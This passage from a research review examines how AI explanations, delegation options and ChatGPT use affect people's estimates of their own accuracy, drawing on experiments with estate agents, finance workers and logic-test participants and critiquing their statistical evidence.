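Without the explanation, the agents' estimates exceeded their real scores by 43.4 points (54.2 − 10.8). With it, the gap was 29.3 points (43.7 − 14.4), about 14 points smaller. About 10.5 of those points came from lower estimates and 3.6 from higher real scores, but the difference in real scores was not significant and may be due to chance. Even with the explanation, the agents expected to get about three times as many prices right as they did.

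The explanation did not significantly change how accurate the agents thought the AI was (63.8% without it, 68.7% with it). Von Zahn and colleagues infer that the agents came to doubt themselves, rather than deciding that the task was hard for everyone.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's price

For each of four flats, the agents chose whether to predict the price themselves or delegate the prediction to the AI. They chose before seeing the AI's price, so they could not copy it or judge whether it looked plausible, and had to rely on what they thought of their own ability and the AI's. Everyone later priced all four flats, including any they had delegated, so delegating saved no time and the researchers could measure everyone's unaided accuracy.

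| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flats delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Agents' average error on flats they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| AI's average error on delegated flats | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error on all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Some of the improvement came from using the AI more. If the agents without an explanation had delegated 54% of the flats, with the same average errors on the flats they delegated and those they didn't, their overall error would have been 0.54 × €130,366 + 0.46 × €477,712, or about €290,000. Delegating more accounts for roughly €45,000 of the €151,000 improvement, so most of it must have come from smaller errors within each group of flats. The AI's average error on all the flats was €113,524, so even the agents with an explanation would have done better to delegate everything.

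The agents might have made smaller errors because they learned from the charts how to price flats. To check this, von Zahn and colleagues made the agents decide about one of the four flats before seeing any facts about it. In these "uninformed" trials, an agent cannot tell whether she would price the flat well, so knowing her own limits doesn't help her choose. But if she had learned about pricing from the charts, she should still price the flat better once she sees the facts.

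On flats that agents kept without seeing the facts, the explanation made a difference of less than €1,000. The charts also didn't change how much weight the agents gave to each fact, or help them guess what the AI would predict. This is reasonable evidence that the agents didn't learn from the explanations, although it comes from only 77 prices.

The uninformed trials also complicate the main result. The table shows the researchers' estimates of agents' average error on the flats they kept, relative to agents who saw the facts before choosing but had no explanation.

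| | Saw the facts before choosing | Chose without the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | −€139,000 |
| Explanation | −€174,000 | −€138,000 |

Without an explanation, agents did much worse on flats they had chosen to keep after seeing the facts than on flats they had kept blindly. With an explanation, seeing the facts first reduced their errors by about €35,000. So the explanation seems to have helped mostly by preventing bad choices rather than producing very good ones. Overconfident agents may have kept flats that looked easy to price but weren't. However, a few wildly wrong prices could also have produced this pattern, and the €139,000 difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

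It is also unclear how much of the extra delegation was due to lower confidence. Von Zahn and colleagues attribute about 23% of it to the smaller estimation gap (95% interval 8% to 38%). In a separate analysis, they attribute 31% to trust in the AI, which rose by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Trust did not explain why the agents chose better. These shares are less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not confidence or trust.

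### Finance workers predicting loan repayments

For the second experiment, von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and kept 152 after excluding inattentive participants. The participants predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub, a lending website, had repaid their loans. They saw six facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and job title, and knew that half of the loans had ended in default. The explanation was again a set of general charts with three examples, but this time each chart had a written description.

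The estimation gap was 11.8 points without the explanation and 4.2 points with it. Most of the difference came from lower score estimates, though that drop was not quite significant by itself (p = 0.067). As in the first experiment, expectations of the AI hardly changed.

People delegated 59.1% of the loans with the explanation and 53.5% without it. The share of loans for which the chosen predictor, human or AI, was right rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Delegating more cases at random would change accuracy by:

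**extra share delegated × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy)**

The AI was right on slightly under 70% of the loans, and people in an earlier trial had been right on about 56.5%. Delegating another 5.6% of the loans at random would therefore have raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points (0.056 × 13.5), but it rose by 2.8 points. The difference suggests that people chose better which loans to delegate, although the explanation group may also have been slightly better at predicting repayment.

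### Telling hard loans from easy ones

The estimation gap can shrink even if people don't know which cases they will get wrong. To measure this knowledge, called resolution, von Zahn and colleagues asked people how confident they were about each loan. They then compared easy loans, which at least 70% of people in the earlier trial had predicted correctly, with the rest.

| Loans | Correct in the earlier trial | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
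|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

With the explanation, confidence fell by 6.5 points on the hard loans and 3.6 on the easy ones, a significant difference. The explanation therefore improved resolution, but from a very low level. People were only 2.3 points more confident about easy loans than hard ones without the explanation and 5.2 points more confident with it, while their accuracy differed by 34 points. This measures whether people recognised loans that most people find hard, which is not quite the same as recognising their own mistakes.

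Before people saw the facts about a loan, the explanation lowered their confidence about equally for easy and hard loans. One would expect this if the explanation made people more doubtful in general and the facts then helped them decide which loans to be doubtful about.

### Delegation as a use of self-knowledge

Resolution matters more when a person and the AI are good at different cases, because she has to know which ones to keep for herself. If the AI is better than her on nearly every case, as it probably was on the flats, she can do well just by knowing that she is bad at the task and delegating everything.

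In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), online workers classified 100 photographs without any explanations. They scored 71.7% alone and 74.0% when they could delegate photographs to an AI that scored 77.0%. Accuracy reached 87.0% when the AI instead delegated the photographs it was least sure about to people. The AI's confidence estimates were good enough to identify photographs it was likely to get wrong.

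People's estimates were much less useful. They were more certain about the easiest photographs, but their certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty for photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right. In a second experiment, some people were told to delegate a photograph to the AI unless they were certain. They delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% for people who weren't told this, but their accuracy was only about two points higher, which was not significant. Although they were willing to use the AI, they didn't know which photographs they needed it for.

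Self-doubt is also only one reason to delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) let 240 people delegate grammar, travel-planning and picture questions to a simulated AI. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted delegation better than their self-confidence did, though self-confidence also had an effect of its own. Von Zahn and colleagues, by contrast, draw on theories of metacognition and treat self-doubt as the main reason.

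The two results are compatible. Biswas and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every question, which gave them good reason to base their decisions on the AI's record. The estate agents and finance workers got no feedback until the end. The estate agents may also have been comparing themselves with the AI. They expected it to beat them by about 10 points without an explanation and by 25 with one. The gap grew mostly because they expected less of themselves.

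### When the AI's reasoning differs from one's own

Von Zahn and colleagues think the explanations lowered confidence by showing people that the AI reasoned differently. They give the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She may start to doubt her judgement of new clients and delegate those decisions to the AI. Something similar may have happened with the flats. The charts showed that location had a large and variable effect on prices in Munich and Berlin, and delegation rose by 37 points in Munich and 31 in Berlin.

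As a test of the idea, the finance workers rated how far they agreed that the AI's approach was similar to their own. Confidence hardly changed among people who saw the explanation and reported high similarity. It fell substantially among the others, and more on hard loans than on easy ones.

This fits the theory, but the researchers did not assign people to an AI that agreed or disagreed with them. They split the explanation group by its answers and compared each part with everyone in the other group. People who are sure of themselves may be more likely to say that a competent AI thinks as they do, so they might have been more confident anyway. The "low" group also included everyone who mildly agreed (5 out of 7), and many of them had probably not noticed any contradiction.

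The charts might also have lowered confidence just by looking complicated. People confused by them would feel less sure of themselves, and would probably also say that the AI's approach differed from their own. Neither experiment included a group with irrelevant charts, which would have tested this as random highlights did for the hotel reviews. But confidence dropped more on hard loans, which counts against this explanation, since confusion alone should lower confidence equally for all loans.

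*Please take over* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, also studied estate agents who could delegate flats to an AI. Explanations increased delegation overall, but agents who knew less about the market delegated more only if the explanations matched what they already believed. If disagreement with the AI makes people doubt themselves and delegate, these agents should have done the opposite. Perhaps people with little knowledge use their own beliefs to judge the AI, and so reject one that disagrees with them.

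### Why confidence fell here and rose elsewhere

On the visual puzzles, people became slightly more confident after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer. Three differences in design could explain the opposite result here.

The explanation was general, and people saw it before starting. Unlike an explanation of a single answer, a chart of how building age affects prices doesn't give people reasons to accept a particular price. It is more like a short lesson on the task, and may draw attention to things that people had overlooked. Von Zahn and colleagues contrast it with the case-by-case explanations that *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) studied. Those explanations changed how people thought about the task only when they confirmed what people already believed.

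The estate agents also had no AI answer to adopt, so they had only their own knowledge to rely on. Someone who accepts an answer along with a good argument for it has a reason to be more confident in their final choice, even if they couldn't have worked it out themselves.

Finally, the researchers asked about people's ability without the AI, whereas people doing the puzzles rated their confidence in an answer the AI had helped them reach. An explanation could make someone surer of that answer but less sure that she would have found it alone, and she could be right on both counts. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but nobody has varied these three features separately to find out which matters most.

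General information given in advance does not always lower confidence. In *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026), 240 people chose whether to predict strangers' incomes themselves or delegate to an AI, again without seeing its answers. Beforehand, some saw how income varied with age, education and other features, some saw how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and some saw both. These groups rated their own ability at 74% to 80% on average, compared with 72% for people who saw neither. The information made people base their delegation choices more on how they rated the AI for each case, but it did not significantly improve the results.

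None of that information showed how the AI weighed each feature, so it was not an explanation. People could not compare the AI's reasoning with their own, a step von Zahn and colleagues consider essential. Spitzer and Holstein's participants were also members of the public who said they knew little about the task, and they may have had no firm method of their own to reconsider.

### People who are not overconfident

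Lowering people's confidence improves their estimates of their own accuracy only if they were overconfident. The estate agents expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8%, so almost anything that discouraged them would have narrowed the gap. If the same explanation took 10.5 points off the estimate of an agent who expected 45% and scored 50%, her estimate would go from 5 points too low to 15.5 points too low.

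Something like this happened on the easy loans, where people's confidence was already 10.7 points below the earlier group's accuracy without the explanation and 14.3 points below it with the explanation. The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* acknowledges the potential downside of "lowering confidence even when individuals perform well". The study also found little sign that explanations can raise confidence that is too low. People who thought the AI reasoned as they did became slightly more confident about easy loans, but the increase was only marginally significant.

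Too little confidence can lead people to delegate cases they would have got right. The explanation did not significantly increase delegation of the easy loans, so there is no clear evidence of this harm yet. The harm might be greater among experts who are better than the AI at part of their job, because they would lose more accuracy by delegating that part.

The best reply to the objection is that confidence fell more on the hard loans, where it was too high, which general discouragement would not cause. But the difference was only about three points, and a simpler message might have the same effect. The researchers could have tested this by telling some of the estate agents that their colleagues usually get about one price in nine right. If that narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy just as much, the charts would be worth showing only if they also helped people choose which flats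 to keep.

An organisation can check whether its staff are overconfident before showing them any explanations. It could give them 30 old cases with known outcomes, ask how many they expect to get right, and compare their estimates with their scores. If most of them already underestimate their scores, a general explanation that makes them doubt themselves is likely to make their estimates less accurate.

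## Estimating one's score on logic questions

The estate agents and finance workers estimated how well they would do by themselves. People who work with an AI also need to judge the answers they reach with its help, which depend on the AI's ability as well as their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether explanations or a tutorial make such estimates more accurate.

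Their 249 online participants each answered 16 difficult logic questions with four options. They first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The questions came in sets of six, four and six. In each set of six, the researchers had the AI answer four questions correctly and two incorrectly, an accuracy of 67%.

Half of the participants also saw explanations generated with LogiFormer, a language model that divides a text into "logic units", short passages connected by causal relations. The explanations highlighted the five units that carried the most weight in the model. LogiFormer could produce highlights for any of the four options, so the AI's wrong answers came with explanations too.

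After each set of six questions, He and colleagues asked, "how many questions do you estimate to have been answered correctly?" They specified that this meant the final answers, given after the AI's advice.

The highlights made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the AI. Only 28% of the people who saw them rated them helpful or very helpful. He and colleagues conclude that the highlights did not help people judge their own scores either. But they tested only whether highlights added to the tutorial's effect among 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score. Comparing the first estimates of all 249 people would have been more informative, because half of them had seen highlights and none had yet taken the tutorial.

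### Do people who overestimate themselves ignore the AI?

On the first six questions, 101 people overestimated their score. The table compares them with everyone else.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |

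People who overestimated their own score would have scored 67% by copying the AI, 22 percentage points more than they did. He et al. conclude that people who think too highly of their own ability rely too little on the AI.

That is plausible, but rejecting good advice could also make people overestimators by lowering their scores. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four questions right. One follows the AI's good advice and gets four right. The other rejects it twice and gets two right, so she counts as an overestimator although her estimate was the same as his.

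The second set of six questions gives slightly better evidence, because the researchers didn't use scores on it to classify people. Among people who took the tutorial, those who had overestimated their first score agreed with the AI on 57% of the new questions, compared with 70% for those who had underestimated it. So some people seem more reluctant than others to follow the AI, but it remains unclear whether overconfidence is the reason. Researchers could test this by measuring overconfidence on questions that people answer without any AI, then seeing how those people treat its advice on new ones.

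### A tutorial that showed people their mistakes

Between the two sets of six questions, 124 participants took the tutorial, in which they answered four questions and learned the correct answer to each. When they got one wrong, they also read an explanation, written by the researchers, of why the right answer was right and theirs was wrong. Everyone else answered the same four questions without feedback.

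Of the people who took the tutorial, 50 had overestimated their score on the first set of questions and 37 had underestimated it. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions on the first set and 1.14 on the second. Both the overestimators and the underestimators improved significantly.

Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. In this analysis, He and colleagues left out people whose first estimate was exactly right, so everyone included had missed by at least one question and many could only get closer. A comparison with participants who had no tutorial could have shown how much estimates improve without one, but the analysis compared each person's later estimate only with their earlier one.

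The tutorial also seemed to harm people who had underestimated themselves, whose accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Accuracy among those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, which was not significant. When the AI disagreed with an underestimator's correct answer, the underestimator kept it 72% of the time before the tutorial but only 30% afterwards.

He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI, or trusted it less after seeing it make mistakes. (It was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, a worse record than on the rest of the test.) Neither explanation fits the results very well. The underestimators agreed with the AI about as often after the tutorial as before (70% of the time, compared with 68%), and they more often abandoned their own correct answers for the AI's.

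Luck could explain much of the drop. On six questions, it gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. People who score better than they expected have often been lucky and those who score worse unlucky, so one would expect both groups to move towards the average on a new set of questions. They ended up only four points apart. The tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy on the second set when He and colleagues compared everyone who had taken it with everyone who hadn't.

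I would therefore treat the harm as a possibility to check for, as with the charts that von Zahn and colleagues showed to professionals.

### Twenty questions with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 20 LSAT questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open alongside. They had to send it at least one message about each question, and could use a button to copy the question into the chat. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had solved correctly "using the AI".

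In the first study, 246 people did this. Fernandes and colleagues compared their scores with those of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without help in an earlier study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. The unaided group averaged 9.5 correct answers. The second study had its own comparison group, and people in both groups could earn extra money if their estimate was close to their real score.

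| Group | Real score (of 20) | Score estimate | Estimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| Second study, ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Second study, no AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |

ChatGPT users scored about 3.5 points higher than people who didn't use it, but overestimated their own scores by nearly four points. In the first study, nobody answered more than 16 questions correctly, and the average estimate was higher than the best actual score.

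In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores just as much as people using ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates by 3.5, so the gap stayed about the same. This doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which suggests that the AI caused the overestimation. The paper's title is more accurate, since people did better with ChatGPT but were no wiser about how well they had done.

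The comparison is not perfect. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too fast. This may have removed many of the weakest unaided participants. In the first study, overestimation was greater with ChatGPT than in the earlier sample, according to a statistical model. But that sample came from a different study, and its participants had answered a question that didn't mention AI.

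Both studies tested the effect of access to a chatbot. No group saw ChatGPT's answers without its reasons, so these results cannot show whether explanations make people overestimate their scores. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers, which is a reason to suspect that explanations might have this effect. Researchers could test this by giving one group ChatGPT's answers alone and another the same answers with reasons, then comparing each group's estimates with its scores.

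### Overrating oneself or overrating the chatbot

A person who copies most of ChatGPT's answers can overestimate her score just by overestimating ChatGPT, even if she doesn't overestimate her own ability. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on it, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer without checking it.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people in that study how many of the 20 questions ChatGPT would have solved alone. The average answer was 17.7. (Some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the average was about the same in subgroups whose answers varied little.) ChatGPT averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it on the questions 100 times. People overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, slightly more than they overestimated their own score with its help.

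Participants thought they would have solved only 11.6 of the 20 questions without ChatGPT, which was still about two more than unaided people in the earlier sample actually solved. Before seeing any questions, they expected to get 16.0 right with ChatGPT's help. After working through all 20, they raised that estimate to 16.5, which was further from their actual score.

This suggests that many people estimated their score from what they believed about ChatGPT. If so, telling them that it gets about 14 of these 20 questions right might close much of the gap. People without AI could not have estimated their scores this way, so their equally large gap must have had another cause.

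ChatGPT also barely changed resolution. In the second study, people who used it were 3.4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.5 points for people without AI. In both groups, people would have been more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 61% or 62% of the time. They had some idea which answers were doubtful, but not enough to identify many of their mistakes.

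### People who say they understand AI

Fernandes and colleagues gave the ChatGPT users a questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to assess it critically and their practical use of it. People who reported more technical understanding gave higher estimates without scoring higher, so their estimation gaps were larger. The correlation between technical understanding and the estimation gap was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second.

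The same result in two separate samples is unlikely to be due to chance, but the relationship is weak and accounts for about 4% of the variation in the gap. The correlations for the other two parts of the questionnaire were smaller and mostly not significant.

People also rated their own knowledge of AI, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who tends to overrate herself may claim both to understand AI well and to have scored high on the test. The correlation would then come from this tendency, not from knowledge of AI. A short quiz on how language models work would have measured that knowledge directly. Giving the questionnaire to people who worked without ChatGPT would also have helped. If their answers were related to overestimation just as strongly, the finding would not be specific to working with AI.

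### The Dunning–Kruger pattern with AI help

The 1999 study that described the Dunning–Kruger effect found that the best performers underestimate themselves and the weakest overestimate themselves. Students took its logic test without AI. The bottom quarter got 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter got 17, but both groups thought they had got about 14 (PsyPost, *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong*, 2023).

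He and colleagues gave people AI advice. On the first six questions, 46 of the 63 lowest scorers overestimated their scores, compared with seven of the 63 highest scorers. More than half of the highest scorers underestimated theirs.

By contrast, Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears when people use ChatGPT, although the figures from their first study initially seem to contradict this.

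| Real score (of 20) | People | Score estimate | Estimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | +4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | +3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | +2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | +1.7 |

The weakest group still overestimated most, and the difference between it and the strongest group was significant. The claim that the effect disappears comes from a statistical model, in which each person has a skill level θ (theta) and:

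**expected real score = Φ(θ)**

**expected score estimate = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)**

Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a percentage, so a skill of zero gives a score of 50%. The bias b raises or lowers everyone's estimate. Fernandes and colleagues call σ (sigma) noise. When σ is 1, estimates rise with skill as fast as real scores do, apart from the bias. When σ is above 1, estimates differ less from person to person than skill does, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones guess too low. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if b is above zero and σ is above 1.

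The model gave a bias of 0.23 and a σ of 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI, and a bias of 0.45 and a σ of 1.01 for ChatGPT users in the first study.

| Real score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who gets 80% right underestimates her score by seven points without AI and overestimates it by ten with ChatGPT. According to this model, the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears because strong performers start to overestimate themselves too, while weak performers get no better at judging their scores.

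It is still safer to say that the pattern was weaker among ChatGPT users than that it "disappears". In the second study, σ was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without it, and the margins of error overlapped. The weakest quarter of ChatGPT users again overestimated their scores significantly more than the strongest quarter did. Measured in standard deviations, this difference was about half as large as in the group without AI (0.73 compared with 1.42).

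ChatGPT also reduced how much the Dunning–Kruger pattern could depend on people's own skill. More than half of its users in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, probably because they had mostly handed in its answers. "Weak" and "strong" users therefore often differed by only one or two questions, which could depend on what ChatGPT happened to reply. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people answered first and often kept their own answer, so their scores still depended heavily on their own ability. They also had only six questions, which gave luck more influence over who counted as weak or strong, and luck alone can produce part of the pattern.

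Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, discusses both studies and argues against the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse. Koch proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with AI, so confidence rises among the skilled and the unskilled alike. This fits the results for the ChatGPT users fairly well. Koch also writes that the gap between estimated and real scores widens with AI, but the second study, which had the better comparison group, found no such change.

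### Predicting a test without the AI

People who overestimate how well they do with a chatbot may still have a realistic or even pessimistic view of what they can do without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, asked 704 participants about this in an August 2026 experiment that used fraction arithmetic instead of logic.

Participants solved ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each. One group practised alone, and the other four could use an AI assistant that gave hints unless asked for the full answer. Some of these four groups also read notes about how they had been using the assistant, earned more points for asking for less help, or both. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help before attempting them.

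People in every group did better than they had predicted, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions on average. Those who had practised alone predicted about 3.0 correct answers and got 3.9. Those who had only the assistant predicted about 3.2 and got 3.7. The error did not differ significantly among the five groups. The notes about using the assistant led people to ask for fewer full answers and improved their test scores, but did not make their predictions noticeably more accurate.

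The table shows how the questions differed between the studies.

| Study | Score that people estimated | When they estimated it | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Six logic questions with AI advice | After answering them | Mixed (101 of 249 too high on the first set) |
| Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT groups | 20 logic questions with ChatGPT | After answering them | Too high, by 3.5 and 3.8 questions |
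| Fernandes and colleagues, no AI | The same 20 questions without help | After answering them | Too high, by 3.9 questions |
| Maier and colleagues | Six fraction problems without help | After practice, before the test | Too low in all five groups, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions |

Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend more on the kind of task than on whether they have AI. People without AI also overestimated themselves on the LSAT questions, and more people underestimated than overestimated their scores on the hotel reviews, even though most of them had some help. These results therefore don't show that people generally overestimate what they can do with AI and underestimate what they can do alone. A wrong answer to a logic question can look sensible, whereas someone who can't divide fractions usually knows it. The participants in the fractions experiment had also just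 seen the correct solutions to ten similar problems.

People's predictions were cautious even after that feedback. Those who practised alone got 68% of the practice problems right but predicted that they would get only about half of the test right. Those who had only the assistant got 77% right in practice and predicted about 53% for the test. This second group seem to have realised that the AI had raised their practice scores, but they overcorrected, since they got 62% of the test right.

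The group without AI underestimated its score most, by 0.93 questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 in the four groups with the assistant. This could be weak evidence that practising with an AI makes people more optimistic about working alone. But nearly a third of the people who had only the assistant never used it, and only 39% ever asked it for a full answer. An experiment in which people relied more on the assistant would be a better test.

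## Why estimated and real scores come apart

ChatGPT users overestimated their scores on law-school questions, while people about to take a fractions test underestimated theirs. Any explanation has to account for both errors.

Suppose someone would get 11 of 20 questions right alone and gets 15 right with an AI's help. She would underestimate her score at 11 if she counted only the questions she could work out herself, and overestimate it at 18 if she went by how convincing each answer felt. The gap also depends on the AI's accuracy, which changes her real score but not necessarily her guess.

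| Real score with help | Estimation gap if she says 11 | Estimation gap if she says 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the AI misleads her) | +2 | +9 |
| 15 | −4 | +3 |
| 19 (the AI is nearly always right) | −8 | −1 |

So some studies can find overestimates and others underestimates, even if people judge themselves the same way in all of them. A small average gap between estimated and real scores can also hide large individual errors. If seven people each scored 15, and four of them guessed 18 while three guessed 11, their average estimate would be 15, although each person was wrong by three or four questions.

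Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people misjudge their scores. Experiments that vary the explanation have tested only one of these reasons, that a fluent explanation makes an answer feel right. The evidence for the others comes from quizzes without AI, experiments that gave or withheld help, and arithmetic.

### Answers that feel right

People taking a test can rarely check their answers, so they judge them by indirect signs. The psychologists Koriat, Ackerman and Thompson developed this idea, which *Knowing (Not) to Know* summarises. An answer feels right if it comes quickly, seems familiar or fits what the person already believes, and feels wrong if something conflicts with it. This feeling also guides what people do next. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of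 switching to the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with them.

Such feelings are often informative. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who had practised alone would be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 75% of the time. For those who had practised with only the assistant, it was 70%. Unaided people managed about 61% on the LSAT questions. (The fractions figures leave out everyone who got all the test questions right or all of them wrong, over 40% of participants.)

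An explanation can create the same feeling when the answer is wrong. A language model writes smooth, orderly paragraphs whether or not its answer is correct, and readers may take the smoothness as a sign that the answer is true. If so, explanations should raise confidence in right and wrong answers about equally, and people should get no better at telling them apart.

Most of the evidence fits this prediction. Confidence on the visual puzzles rose only after people saw an explanation. Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in the explanation's effect between right and wrong AI answers, but 27 people are too few to rule one out. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, though this was confidence in the AI's answer rather than in people's own judgement. The fact-checking experiment is evidence against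 the prediction, because explanations did not raise confidence. Its participants could open the source documents, which may have given them a better basis for their confidence than the explanations did.

The same theory can explain why the estate agents and finance workers became less sure of themselves, since a conflict with the AI's reasoning is also a sign that something is wrong. Covering both results is an advantage, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can attribute any rise in confidence to fluency and any fall to conflict. They could test the theory more strictly by giving people the same argument in clear and in clumsy prose. If fluency matters, the clear version should make people more confident.

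The AI's tone may work in a similar way. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. The experiment varied how sure the AI sounded but not the reasons it gave.

It is less clear whether fluent explanations also raise people's estimates of their own scores. He and colleagues found no sign of this in a limited test, but the explanations they used were highlighted passages, which are not very fluent as explanations.

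### Estimating a total

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) showed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people's estimates of how many questions they got right differ from what their confidence in each answer implies. For example, someone who is 80% sure of each of 20 answers generally does not estimate that she got 16 right.

They gave 80 students in Konstanz two sets of questions with two options each. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other had 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, with the cities drawn at random from all those with over 100,000. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. A second experiment, with 97 new students, was similar. The table shows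 its results for the students who again estimated their scores after every 50 questions.

| Questions | Correct | Average trial confidence | Score estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 52.9% | 66.7% | about 50% |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 56.8% | 71.0% | 52.0% |
| Cities, first experiment | 71.7% | 70.8% | about 53% |
| Cities, second experiment | 74.5% | 79.2% | 63.5% |

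The students' estimates of their total scores were always well below their average confidence in single answers, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call the confidence–frequency effect. On the general knowledge questions, they were overconfident about single answers by about 14 points, but their estimates of the total were nearly right or a little low. On the city questions, their confidence was close to their accuracy, but they underestimated their totals by 11 to 18 points.

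Their explanation is that people use different information to answer the two questions. Asked about one pair of cities, a student looks for a clue, such as which city has a team in the top football league. In West Germany at the time, the city with a team was the larger one in 91% of cases. Asked how many of 50 answers were right, she thinks of how she usually does on quizzes. Quiz writers like questions on which the usual clues fail, so she is too confident about single answers, but she has taken enough quizzes to allow for this when she estimates her total. When the researchers draw the questions at random, her clues work as well as they do in daily life, but she still expects a typical quiz and underestimates her total.

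Gigerenzer and colleagues also checked whether the rating scale had caused the effect, since students could not report confidence below 50%. Letting half of the students in the second experiment use the whole scale from 0% to 100% made little difference. But when students estimated after every two questions instead of every 50, the gap between confidence and estimates fell from 18.9 points to 6.9 on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. The researchers think that students could still remember how sure they had been of two answers and based their estimates on that.

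After the second experiment, 67 of the students estimated that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong. They did not see this as a contradiction. Most explained that they had been sure of each answer but knew that a few would be wrong, and did not know which.

None of these students had an AI, but the data from Fernandes and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the effect persists when people have one. In their second study, people rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". Weighting their confidence in right and wrong answers by the number of each gives these averages.

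| Group | Correct | Average trial confidence | Score estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 75 of 100 | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 67% | 85 of 100 | 86% |

Without AI, people's estimates of their total score were seven points below their average confidence, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect, but with ChatGPT the two were practically equal. They were also close for ChatGPT users in the first study, whose average confidence was 81 and whose estimate was 82%. A slider position is not quite a percentage, so confidence can only be loosely compared with real scores, but both groups used the same slider.

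One possible reason is that most adults have taken many marked tests alone but few with a chatbot. Someone working without AI can remember how such tests usually went and lower her estimate, while someone using ChatGPT has few such results to recall and may rely on how sure she felt or on ChatGPT's reputation. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving some people several marked tests with ChatGPT before asking them to estimate their score on a new one.

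People can also misjudge their scores when they rely on past tests. People without AI still overestimated their LSAT scores, perhaps because the questions were harder than the ones they remembered. Gigerenzer and colleagues expect estimates of a total score to be accurate only when a test resembles the ones a person has taken before, and never claimed that these estimates are always better than confidence in single answers.

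### Keeping track of the AI's share

The woman in the example who says 11 leaves out the four answers she got from the AI. She could instead forget that those answers came from the AI. She may then still correctly say that she got 15 right, but she would be wrong to say 15 again when asked how she would do alone. A study that asks for only one of these estimates can therefore miss a mistake that affects the other.

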